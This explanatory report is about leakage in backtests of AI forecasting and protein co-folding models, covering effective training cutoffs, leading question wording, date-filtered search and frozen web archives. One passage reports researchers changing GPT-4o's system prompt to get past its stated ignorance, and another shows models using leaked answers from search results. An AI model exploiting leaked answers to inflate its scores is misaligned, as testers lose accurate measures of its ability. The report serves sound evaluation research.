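*Survivorship bias* arises when a dataset leaves out whatever failed before someone compiled it. Suppose 100 companies were trading in January 2020. By 2026, 80 are still trading and have gained 10 percent on average, while the other 20 have closed after losing 60 percent. An investor who put equal amounts into all 100 would have lost 4 percent (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4). A tester who downloads today's list of companies and looks up their 2020 prices will find a gain of 10 percent.

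Splitting these prices by date does not help, because the training and test periods contain the same 80 survivors. The list of companies leaks information, since nobody could have known in 2020 which ones would survive.

Burton Malkiel measured survivorship bias in American mutual funds in *Returns from Investing in Equity Mutual Funds 1971 to 1991* (1995), using records that included funds that had since disappeared. Between 1982 and 1991, the surviving funds returned an average of about 17.1 percent a year, all funds about 15.7 percent, and the S&P 500 about 17.5 percent. An investor looking only at the survivors would have concluded that fund managers almost matched the market, when the average fund trailed it by nearly two percentage points a year.

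Forecasting questions that a tester writes from later news reports can have the same bias, because news outlets rarely cover plans that quietly failed.

### New structures that resemble old ones

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. Biologists call a small molecule that attaches this way a *ligand*. *Co-folding* models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, take a protein's sequence and a ligand's chemical formula and predict the shape of the two together. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have determined by experiment. Each structure has a release date, so developers commonly train on structures released up to a certain date and test on later ones.

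In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. For each one, they searched the earlier structures for the closest match and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. The score multiplies the fraction of the binding pocket that corresponds to a pocket in the earlier structure by the fraction to which the two ligands overlap in position and chemistry. If 90 percent of the pocket corresponds and the ligands overlap by 70 percent, the similarity is 63.

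A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's atoms were on average within 0.2 nanometers of their true positions and its distances from the surrounding protein were also accurate. All four models did worse as similarity fell. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes the decline as almost linear and notes that below a similarity of about 80, success rates drop noticeably under the 80 to 90 percent that most papers on these models report. For the least familiar structures, those with a similarity under 20, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) found success rates of 16 to 29 percent for four models, including AlphaFold 3. That test had just 90 ligands, so the differences between the models are uncertain, but the gap from 80 percent is far too large to be chance.

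A date split hides this because most new structures have close relatives among the old ones. Laboratories often study the same protein for years, and Walters points out that they deposit structures similar or identical to earlier ones. In Runs N' Poses, 75 percent of the ligands had a similarity above 50. In PoseBusters, an older test set that developers often use, 87 percent of the structures did. Average scores on both sets therefore mostly reflect performance on familiar material. The version of *Runs N' Poses* on the benchmarking site Polaris leaves out ligands with very common relatives. Only 76 of its 2,073 structures are in the least familiar group, so a model that failed on all 76 and succeeded on 80 percent of the rest would still score 77 percent.

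The unfamiliar structures might be harder to predict. Škrinjar and colleagues checked this with a conventional docking program, which uses physics-based calculations to fit a ligand into a protein. Given the protein's true shape and the location of the pocket, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar ligands are unlikely to be harder to place for physical reasons. The researchers also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar earlier structure and adjusting it slightly. On familiar structures, this came close to AlphaFold 3 when they scored only the ligand's position. The method can't be used in practice, because they needed the true answer to find the closest match, but it shows how well copying alone can score on this kind of test.

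Walters also describes a more direct experiment, in which Masters and colleagues replaced every amino acid near the ligand with a much smaller or much bulkier one. This should have removed the contacts that hold the ligand or filled the space it occupies, but AlphaFold 3 still put the ligand in almost the same place. They tested only three proteins, on an early version of the model, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

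More recent training data did not fix the problem. Boltz-2 was trained on structures up to June 2023, over 25,000 more entries than its predecessor, Boltz-1. Škrinjar and colleagues compared the two on structures released after that date. More of these had close relatives in Boltz-2's training data than in Boltz-1's, but at the same level of similarity, Boltz-2 did not do discernibly better. A developer who looked only at the average could mistake a gain from more familiar test items for improvement on unfamiliar ones.

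Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. Walters reports an optimistic view, common among developers of these models, that most drug discovery concerns well-studied proteins, where the models do well. A test full of familiar structures may be useful to a chemist who is modifying a known drug for a known protein, but its average score is badly misleading for someone working on a new kind of protein.

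It can also be hard to know which kind of similarity to measure. Developers had often screened test sets by comparing protein sequences, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that the usual threshold of 40 percent identity missed many pairs with the same pocket and way of binding. *MIRAGE* (2026) studied predictions of how strongly a ligand binds, rather than where. For one model, the correlation between predicted and measured strength was roughly 0.1 for unfamiliar protein families and 0.5 for familiar ones. It did not rise with the ligand's chemical similarity to earlier ligands, so a tester who checked only the ligands would have missed the problem.

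A test item can therefore date from after the training cutoff and still be nearly a copy of something in the training data. If a central bank leaves interest rates unchanged in March 2026, the decision comes after a language model's December 2025 cutoff, but the announcement may differ from the previous five in little more than the date. Škrinjar and colleagues could measure how similar test items were to training data because the Protein Data Bank is public. Without access to a language model's training text, an outside tester can check whether an event happened after the cutoff, but usually can't measure how closely it resembles that text.

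## Where does a model's knowledge actually end?

A developer usually publishes one training cutoff for a model, even though the model was trained on several kinds of data collected at different times. The model's *effective cutoff*, the date at which its knowledge of a given subject or source actually ends, can be years earlier than the published date or some months later. A later effective cutoff is dangerous for a forecasting test because the training data may include the answers, whereas an earlier one means the model has less information than the tester thinks.

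### Training stages and system prompts

Training begins with *pretraining* on an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the web by programs called crawlers. The published cutoff often refers to this collection.

*Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant. Contractors and users compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favor the answers they prefer. If a contractor working in June prefers an answer that correctly names the winner of an election in May, the model may learn who won. Paleka and colleagues warn that a published cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, while preference data from later months leaks a little information about events after the cutoff. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing software and the developer reinforces the attempts that score well. The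 model could also learn later facts from tasks built from recent material.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of data sources for its Claude 4 models: public web pages as of March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by data-labeling services and contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The list gives a date only for the web pages. For the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) also lists synthetic data from other models. If one of those models has a later cutoff than Sonnet 5.5, its output could contain facts from after Sonnet 5.5's cutoff.

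A *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer puts before each conversation, can add recent facts without any training. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude.ai, whose system prompt reportedly stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Testers can avoid this by using the developer's programming interface to run the model without those instructions.

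### What developers publish

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gave two dates for each model. It defined the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as "the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable", and the "training data cutoff" as "the broader date range of training data used".

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
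| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 |

The reliable date helps users decide when to start checking answers, but a tester needs the date the training data ends. An event from October 2025 falls after Sonnet 4.6's reliable date but within the period its training data covers, so a tester using the reliable date would wrongly treat it as after the training cutoff. This mistake is easy to make because Anthropic's help page gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, five months earlier than the date in the developer documentation.

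The extra months do not always come from the same kind of data. Anthropic says elsewhere in its documentation that Sonnet 4.5 learned from public information through July 2025. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* gives February 2025 as the end of that model's web data, so its data from the months up to July may come from contractors and other sources.

The two dates have converged for Anthropic's newest models. *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both. The November 2026 version of *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four current models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and refers readers to Anthropic's Transparency Hub for the separate dates. The hub's descriptions of the training data for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 contain no dates.

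OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a single knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Google is more open about the limits of a single date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains users may find the model's knowledge "limited to January 2025", 14 months earlier. Google's (2026) summary of the training data for Gemini 3 Pro gives a cutoff of January 2025 and adds that Google may periodically update its models afterwards.

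### Old text in new web crawls

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated effective cutoffs from documents that change over time. It used *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10.

"Dated Data" (Cheng et al., 2024) collected about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and saved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. It then measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version and averaged the results by month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5 percent. It defined the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the model predicted that month's versions best.

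Three early open models were trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. As expected, their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from March 2020. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy, yet its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019.

The training data for these models was public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. They found that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. Many sites copy Wikipedia articles and never update them, so a 2023 crawl contains versions going back to 2016. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were from before 2023.

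Duplicate documents made this worse. Developers try to delete them, but their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so an old version of an article could appear many times while the 2023 version appeared once. The Pile's developers had deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats, the sharp low point in March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

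This method finds the period that a model matches best, which is not the end of its training data. RedPajama learned from Wikipedia text from 2023, so a tester who took mid-2019 as the end of its knowledge and tested it on events from 2020 onwards would risk more than three years of leakage.

### Finding the boundary with questions

For closed models, a tester can ask about dated events and see when the correct answers stop. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) did this for 35 models, using 1,713 questions about events between 2021 and 2025.

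The researchers started with about 80,000 news items and grouped each day's items by topic. The stories they selected had appeared in ten outlets on average. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote about 8,400 questions from these stories, and the researchers checked them all by hand and kept a fifth. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as when an actor unexpectedly died. They rejected questions about scheduled events, such as when Rosh Hashanah began in 2022, and about older facts that appeared in a recent article.

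The prompt instructed each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the correct one. On 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human markers (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

To find the boundary, Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to divide them into segments. In its usual form for changes in an average, PELT chooses the breaks that minimize

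cost = Σ (score − average of its segment)² + penalty × number of breaks

Suppose six weekly scores in a row are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. Without a break, the average is 1 and the squared differences from it add up to 6. A break in the middle reduces that total to zero, so the algorithm adds the break if the penalty for it is below 6. The penalty keeps the algorithm from adding a break every time a week's score dips by chance. Nobody has to choose the number of breaks in advance, so the algorithm can find several drops in one model's scores.

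| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gave when asked | Detected breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
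| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

The cutoff dates in models' own answers were often wrong by a year or more. The developers' dates were better, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores dropped ten months before its published cutoff. Most of these models' knowledge declined before the published date, which is harmless in a forecasting test. The exceptions are Grok-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which each have a second break after the published cutoff. Grok-4's came only one or two months later, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's came seven months later, which suggests that it had been exposed to some text from after its cutoff.

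Twenty-two of the 35 models had more than one break. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may reflect separate training phases, for example a main phase ending in early 2023 and a smaller update later.

This explanation may be wrong. Eleven of the models, from nine developers, have their first break on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase at almost the same time. The questions may become harder around then, or the developers may have used web data that becomes sparser from that point.

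Model size also affects the result. Gemma 3 comes in several sizes with the same published cutoff, but the 4-billion-parameter version's break came in January 2024, four months before the 27-billion-parameter version's last break. The smaller model averaged only 0.36 points before its break, so its score had less room to drop.

A sharp drop can also come from refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95 percent of the questions about events after December 2024, although Anthropic says the model's training data ran until March 2025. The model may have retained something from those last three months, but a refusal scores zero either way.

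Correct answers are ambiguous too. Pęzik and colleagues examined a version of PLLuM, a Polish model made by further pretraining a Mistral model. On 252 questions about events after its cutoff, it got top marks on 20 (7.9 percent), one point on another 10.7 percent, and no points on the rest. The original Mistral model attempted only 15 questions about 2025 and got them all wrong.

They attribute the 20 top marks to guesses and marking errors. One question asked which of two named players won a tennis semi-final, which gives a guesser a 50 percent chance. Another asked when the boxer George Foreman died. The answer that he was still alive in 2025 is wrong, but it could get a high mark because it sounds reasonable. PELT still found the boundary because it detects changes in the average. But a few correct answers after the cutoff don't prove leakage, and a tester can't rule out that a few late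 documents produced some of them.

The boundary also depends on the subject. LLMLagBench takes its questions from 11 British and American news sites, and models are much less accurate about events in some other countries. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on notable events in 22 countries. Even on events before 2023, which all the models' training data should have covered, accuracy for nine countries was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. Accuracy tended to rise with a country's GDP (a rank correlation of 0.73). If a model fails a question about an election in a poorer country, the reason may be thin coverage in its training data, so the failure is weak evidence of when that data ended.

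### The Biden–Xi example

Paleka and colleagues tried to get past a model's refusals by changing its system prompt. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a published cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added a system prompt stating that the model's cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco.

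The answer appears to draw on knowledge from after the cutoff, because officials did not announce the meeting until 8 November. Paleka and colleagues note that they cannot confirm this, since news reports in October had already discussed a possible visit by Xi in November and the model could have guessed the most likely date.

The first answer shows that a refusal is poor evidence of ignorance, since changing one line of the prompt produced the right date. One question isn't enough to tell whether the model remembered the date or guessed it. Using the same prompt with LLMLagBench's questions would be a stronger test, because few of their answers are easy to guess.

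### Membership inference

*Membership inference* tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A tester gives the model an article and records the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). If the model trained on the article, the probabilities should be unusually high. The method requires access to those probabilities, which rules out some closed models. If the training data is public, a tester can search it for the text instead.

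To check that the method works, a tester needs some texts that the model trained on and some that it did not. Articles from before and after the cutoff could serve, but they also differ in when they were written. Articles from 2025 mention people and products that were unknown in 2022, so an older model would predict them worse even if it had trained on neither set, as Lazaridou and colleagues found with news from later months. A method that separates the two sets may therefore be detecting only the age of the articles, not whether the model trained on them.

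*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier results on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Duan and colleagues found that it did little better than chance on the pretraining data of language models. Das and colleagues then built "blind" attacks, which make the same judgment without consulting the model. On nine published test sets, the blind attacks did better than the leading membership inference methods. If a method that ignores the model can do better, those test sets mostly measure differences between texts in the training data and texts outside it.

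Roy and colleagues removed the difference in period by comparing models with different cutoffs on the same date. They collected 299,600 membership scores from seven models, using prompts about 50 large American companies between 2019 and 2024. For each date, they tested whether the scores could identify the models that had that date in their training data. At first the scores seemed to work well, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.99, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

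This turned out to reflect differences in the models' usual scores. Suppose model A always scores around 8 and model B around 4, and A has the later cutoff. For every date between the cutoffs, the model that trained on that date scores higher, even though training on a date doesn't affect either model's score. When Roy and colleagues adjusted each score for the model's usual level, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

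The paper also used a combined score that included how close the date was to the model's cutoff. That feature alone identified the training period perfectly, with an AUC of 1, because the training period was defined by the cutoff. An earlier version of the paper reported that filtering out "memorized" predictions improved trading returns, but that claim was withdrawn after an audit found errors in the backtest.

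The models in this study had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may memorize more. Still, testers can't currently rely on membership inference to tell whether a particular event leaked into a model's training data.

### Buffers and release dates

Testers cannot reliably detect training text from after a model's published cutoff, so they have to leave a margin. Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months after that cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

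Testers have to use judgment in choosing the length of a buffer. A three-month buffer would have been too short for GPT-3.5 Turbo if its second break reflects real knowledge. It would also be too short for Claude Sonnet 4.6 if counted from the reliable knowledge cutoff, because the training data continues for five months after that date.

A model's release date is a strict upper limit on its knowledge, since the model cannot have learned from text written after its training ended. For a closed model, this holds only as long as the developer does not update the weights. The tester also has to keep newer text from reaching the model through system prompts or search results.

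Starting the test later than the published cutoff shortens the test period. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* dates the model's launch on Amazon's cloud service to 8 September 2026, 131 days after its published cutoff. A tester working on 1 December 2026 would have 215 days of events if she trusted the cutoff, 123 with a buffer up to the end of July, and 84 if she started from the launch, a 61 percent reduction from the full period.

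For some newer models, testing only on events after the release date excludes fewer events than adding a buffer after the training cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, about two months after the end of its training data. A three-month buffer would exclude September, although no event from that month could have been in the training data.

Both rules also make the forecasts harder. In a test that starts at launch, GPT-6 Astra would be missing at least 131 days of news unless it had a search tool, so its score would probably understate how well it forecasts events soon after its cutoff.

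## Can the questions or the search engine give the answer away?

A test that uses only events from after a model's release can still leak the answers, even though the model's weights cannot contain them. The tester chooses the questions when the outcomes are already public, so her choice can be a clue. If the model has a search tool, the search engine may also return pages that contain the answers.

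### Questions that could only have resolved early

Paleka and colleagues illustrate what they call *logical leakage* with a question from 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" Her death in 2022 settled the question, so a backtest in 2025 could include it. Nobody could have confirmed a "yes" until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can therefore deduce that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health.

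Questions about whether something will happen before a distant date usually leak in the other direction, toward "yes". Suppose a forecasting site has 100 questions, each about whether a different possible war will begin before 2036. By 2024, five of the wars have begun, so the site resolves those questions as "yes" and leaves the other 95 open. A tester who collects resolved questions in 2024 gets only those five, all answered "yes". A forecaster who realizes this can say 100 percent every time and get a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who gives each war a sensible 10 percent gets 0.81.

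Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published datasets. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" At least 3.8 percent of its questions had resolved early and needed no forecasting. The questions in a dataset by Tao and colleagues had all resolved by August 2024, and at least 10 percent of them were trivial for anyone who knew that.

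These shares are large enough to matter. If a forecaster averages 0.20 on ordinary questions and 0 on trivial ones, a 10 percent share of trivial questions lowers its average to 0.18. That 0.02 difference is as large as the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 that Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) measured in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. But a model can use the clue only if it knows or guesses when the test takes place. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that this inflated any published result.

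The proposed remedy is to keep a question only if the tester could by now have verified the answer, whatever it turned out to be. In December 2026, a question about whether a war will begin before October 2026 passes this check. The same question with a deadline of 2036 fails, even if the war has already begun. This simple rule works, but it removes every long-range question. A new model has only a few months of events after its cutoff, so the tester is left with short-range forecasts, and a model that does well on those may not do well at longer range.

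### Questions written from later news

Forecasting sites produce a limited number of good questions, so some researchers have a language model write questions from news articles published after the cutoff. News outlets mostly report things that happened, so the answers lean towards "yes".

Many of these questions are also too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The probability of such an event is close to zero, but a forecaster who knows where the questions come from will say "yes", because nobody would have written the question unless a body had been found there. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of the dataset is questions like this, though they call the estimate subjective.

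They also tested how well a model could answer from the wording alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from the dataset and tested it on later ones. It was given no news articles, and its original training data predated the outcomes. It was right more than 80 percent of the time on yes/no questions, where guessing gets 50 percent, and up to 80 percent of the time on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25 percent. On questions written by people on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it was right only 55 and 59 percent of the time.

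This shows that the clues exist, but not that every model uses them. DeBERTa learned the pattern from other questions in the same dataset, and a model tested without such training may not have learned it.

Dai and colleagues tried to balance their dataset by altering some questions slightly to reverse the answer. This helps with the lean towards "yes", but the questions are still too specific. Questions can also leak the answer more directly, by containing it. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, note that this was true of over 40 percent of the questions selected for another dataset, OpenForesight, before its developers edited them.

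Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, FABench, draws its questions from events people were already waiting for on the as-of date, 1 July 2026. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6 percent first published for the first quarter. The release was already scheduled and a fixed rule sets the threshold, so the outcome cannot influence the question. The first version of FABench does not fully prevent such influence, because the language models that wrote the questions for some subjects could search the open web and see outcomes.

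### What a date filter lets through

Search engines let users limit results to pages from before a certain date, and many backtests have relied on this filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways the filter fails.

Publishers edit old pages. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Old articles also carry new sidebars. One from 2016 had a box of related stories, including a report of a launch in December 2023.

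The date on a page can be wrong. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also give the answer away by leaving something out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

To find out how common this is, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and retrieved about 100 pages for each, using Google's date filter to exclude anything from after the question opened. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). People also rated 134 of the pages, and the model's rating matched theirs on 76 percent of them.

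About a third of the pages leaked information from after the as-of date. At least one page gave a strong hint or the answer for 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo, and at least one revealed the answer outright for 41 and 55 percent, respectively. Leaks were more common for older questions, since publishers had had longer to edit the pages. On Google, 46 percent of pages leaked for questions from 2021, compared with 27 percent for questions from 2025.

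El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes/no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff, with different sets of pages.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| No useful later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Strong hints or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| The answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The clean pages did not help, while the leaking pages cut the score by more than half. The drop overstates the effect on an ordinary backtest, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model received the leaking pages without the clean ones. A forecaster who opens only five of the hundred pages may also miss the leaking ones. But the experiment shows that a model will use a leaked answer when it finds one.

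### Rankings shaped by later events

A search can leak information about the answer even if every page it returns is old and unedited. When a tester limits Google to pages from 2019, Google still ranks them with today's software, which reflects what people have cared about since then.

Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, including one on how the Electoral College works. Most people connect the date with politics because a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but the connection is not entirely new, since Congress already counted electoral votes on that date. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology near the top. This is an odd result for a city of that size, because the institute became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

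Nobody can prove that later events caused these rankings, because nobody can run the Google of 2018 to compare. If later events did cause them, a model researching the risk of a pandemic as of 2018 would get a large hint from the ranking of a page that itself reveals nothing about later events. Checking pages one at a time cannot catch this. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple word-matching formula or with older software, though this may produce much worse search results.

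### Frozen copies of the web

The most thorough defense against edited pages is to save them before anyone knows the outcome. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bench to the Future*, a benchmark from the company FutureSearch. While a question is still open, the company's research agents collect everything they can find about it, which according to FutureSearch is typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages. The model later searches this collection without internet access. The paper reports results comparable to those from forecasting still-open questions with the live internet.

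The second edition, which Liptay and colleagues describe, has 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and resolved by December. They started with 1,499 and dropped those with unclear answers, those whose outcome people could have known before the question was asked, and those with inconsistent dates for writing, saving and resolving. FutureSearch's leaderboard for the third edition lists 2,386 questions. *FutureSim* (2026) takes a similar approach with dated news articles and blocks the model from the web entirely.

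Frozen pages prevent problems from later edits, new sidebars and false dates, but three others remain. The first is how search results are ranked. Wang and colleagues point out that FutureSearch's tool ranks results using a live Google search and then removes pages outside the saved collection, so later events can still affect the order. FutureSearch acknowledges this.

A collection also contains only what somebody thought to save. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 45 percent of the questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50 percent. They can't tell whether the model reasoned badly, the outcome was a real surprise, or the collection lacked the crucial page.

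Finally, the collection of pages stays fixed while newer models are trained on later data. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025 when it answered these questions. Testers therefore need new questions and a new collection for each generation of models, and they have to start collecting pages before the events happen.

FABench avoids some of this by using an archive that wasn't built for the test. It contains about 20 million news pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl saved before 1 July 2026, plus old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. BM25, a word-matching formula, ranks these documents using only statistics from the archive, so later events cannot affect the order.

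GPT-6 Astra's Brier score on FABench was about 0.209 without search and 0.180 with the archive, an improvement that cannot come from leaked pages. Adding screened results from the live web lowered the score to 0.173. Across eight models, the archive alone provided about four fifths of the benefit of both sources together. The archive did less well on technology, health and culture, probably because a news archive does not include the company and regulator pages that are useful for those topics.

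### Screening a live search

Other testers let the model search the live web but remove pages that could give the answer away before the model reads them. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps. Its software adds a date limit to every search, set to the day before the question resolved, and the tested model cannot change it. A second language model then reads each result and removes any that mention something from after that day. *OracleProto* also includes a question only if the tested model's knowledge ends before the date limit.

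Ma and colleagues measured what the second layer adds by giving four models the same 300 questions under three conditions. Scores are percentages of the available points, and random guessing gets about 34%.

| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
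| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the content filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points, even though a model could see at most 20 search results per question. That is more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of 27 model configurations in Ma and colleagues' main benchmark. If a tester compared one model using only a date limit with another using the full filter, the difference in their scores would reflect the filters more than the models.

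Leakage probably accounts for less than the full 13 to 16 points. The filter kept only 40 to 43 percent of the results, and some of those it removed were legitimate, such as schedules of coming events and speculation about them. The experiment does not show how much of the difference is due to leakage.

Some leaks also got through. In a sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, another language model found 137 (1.37 percent) that stated later facts. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks among 1,000 of the results the model had marked as clean. A forecast in this setup typically uses about seven filtered results, so if the leaks were spread evenly, about 9 percent of forecasts would include at least one, though the leak might not reveal the answer.

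The filter also works only if the recorded dates are right. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its resolution date was 8 June, so the filter allowed pages from 7 June, and a report from that day already named the three drivers. With one setting, GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and was right in all three attempts. With another, it did not search and got no points.

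Ma and colleagues don't show the filter the question or the answer, which is sensible because a filter with access to the answer can remove legitimate evidence for being correct. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) has that access, and Wang and colleagues report that it removed a prediction of award nominations because the prediction was correct. The prediction was published two days before the announcement, so a forecaster at the time could have read it.

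Even a filter that has no access to the answer changes the evidence the model sees. Paleka and colleagues describe an article that pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher updated it. The filter removes the updated article, so the model never reads the misleading version that would have been online on the as-of date, which makes its task easier than the original one.

### Looking for leaks afterwards

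A tester can also let the model forecast first and then check what the model read. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system from Bridgewater AIA Labs. They gave a language model the search results and the passages that the forecaster had cited, and asked it to flag any sign of knowledge from after the as-of date.

To check the flags, the researchers read 502 of these records themselves. The language model had caught 16 leaks, missed 9 and raised 65 false alarms. It missed more than a third of the leaks in this sample, although the researchers describe it as a high-recall detector, meaning one that misses few leaks. They estimate that about 1.65 percent of all search results contained a leak.

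The better evidence is that the system's score barely changed when Alur and colleagues removed the flagged forecasts. Its Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.1159 to 0.1161 on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. When they instead replaced the forecast with 50 percent on every question that had at least five flags, the score was 0.1166. If leaks had accounted for much of the system's accuracy, removing most of them should have worsened the score more. The check would still miss a leak through the ranking of search results, since there would be no suspicious passage to flag.

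### Copying human forecasts

When a tester compares a model with a crowd forecast, the model can match the crowd without doing any forecasting, by repeating a probability it found in a search or read during training. Paleka and colleagues mention a question on Manifold about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023.

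Finding the crowd's forecast through search is not leakage if the forecast was made before the as-of date, because a human forecaster could have looked it up too. But it makes comparing the model with the crowd circular.

Alur and colleagues measured how much knowing the market price helps a language model, using the ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets. Without search, the model scored 0.116 on its own and 0.103 when they told it the price, where lower is better. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by copying it. When the model could search, it scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it.

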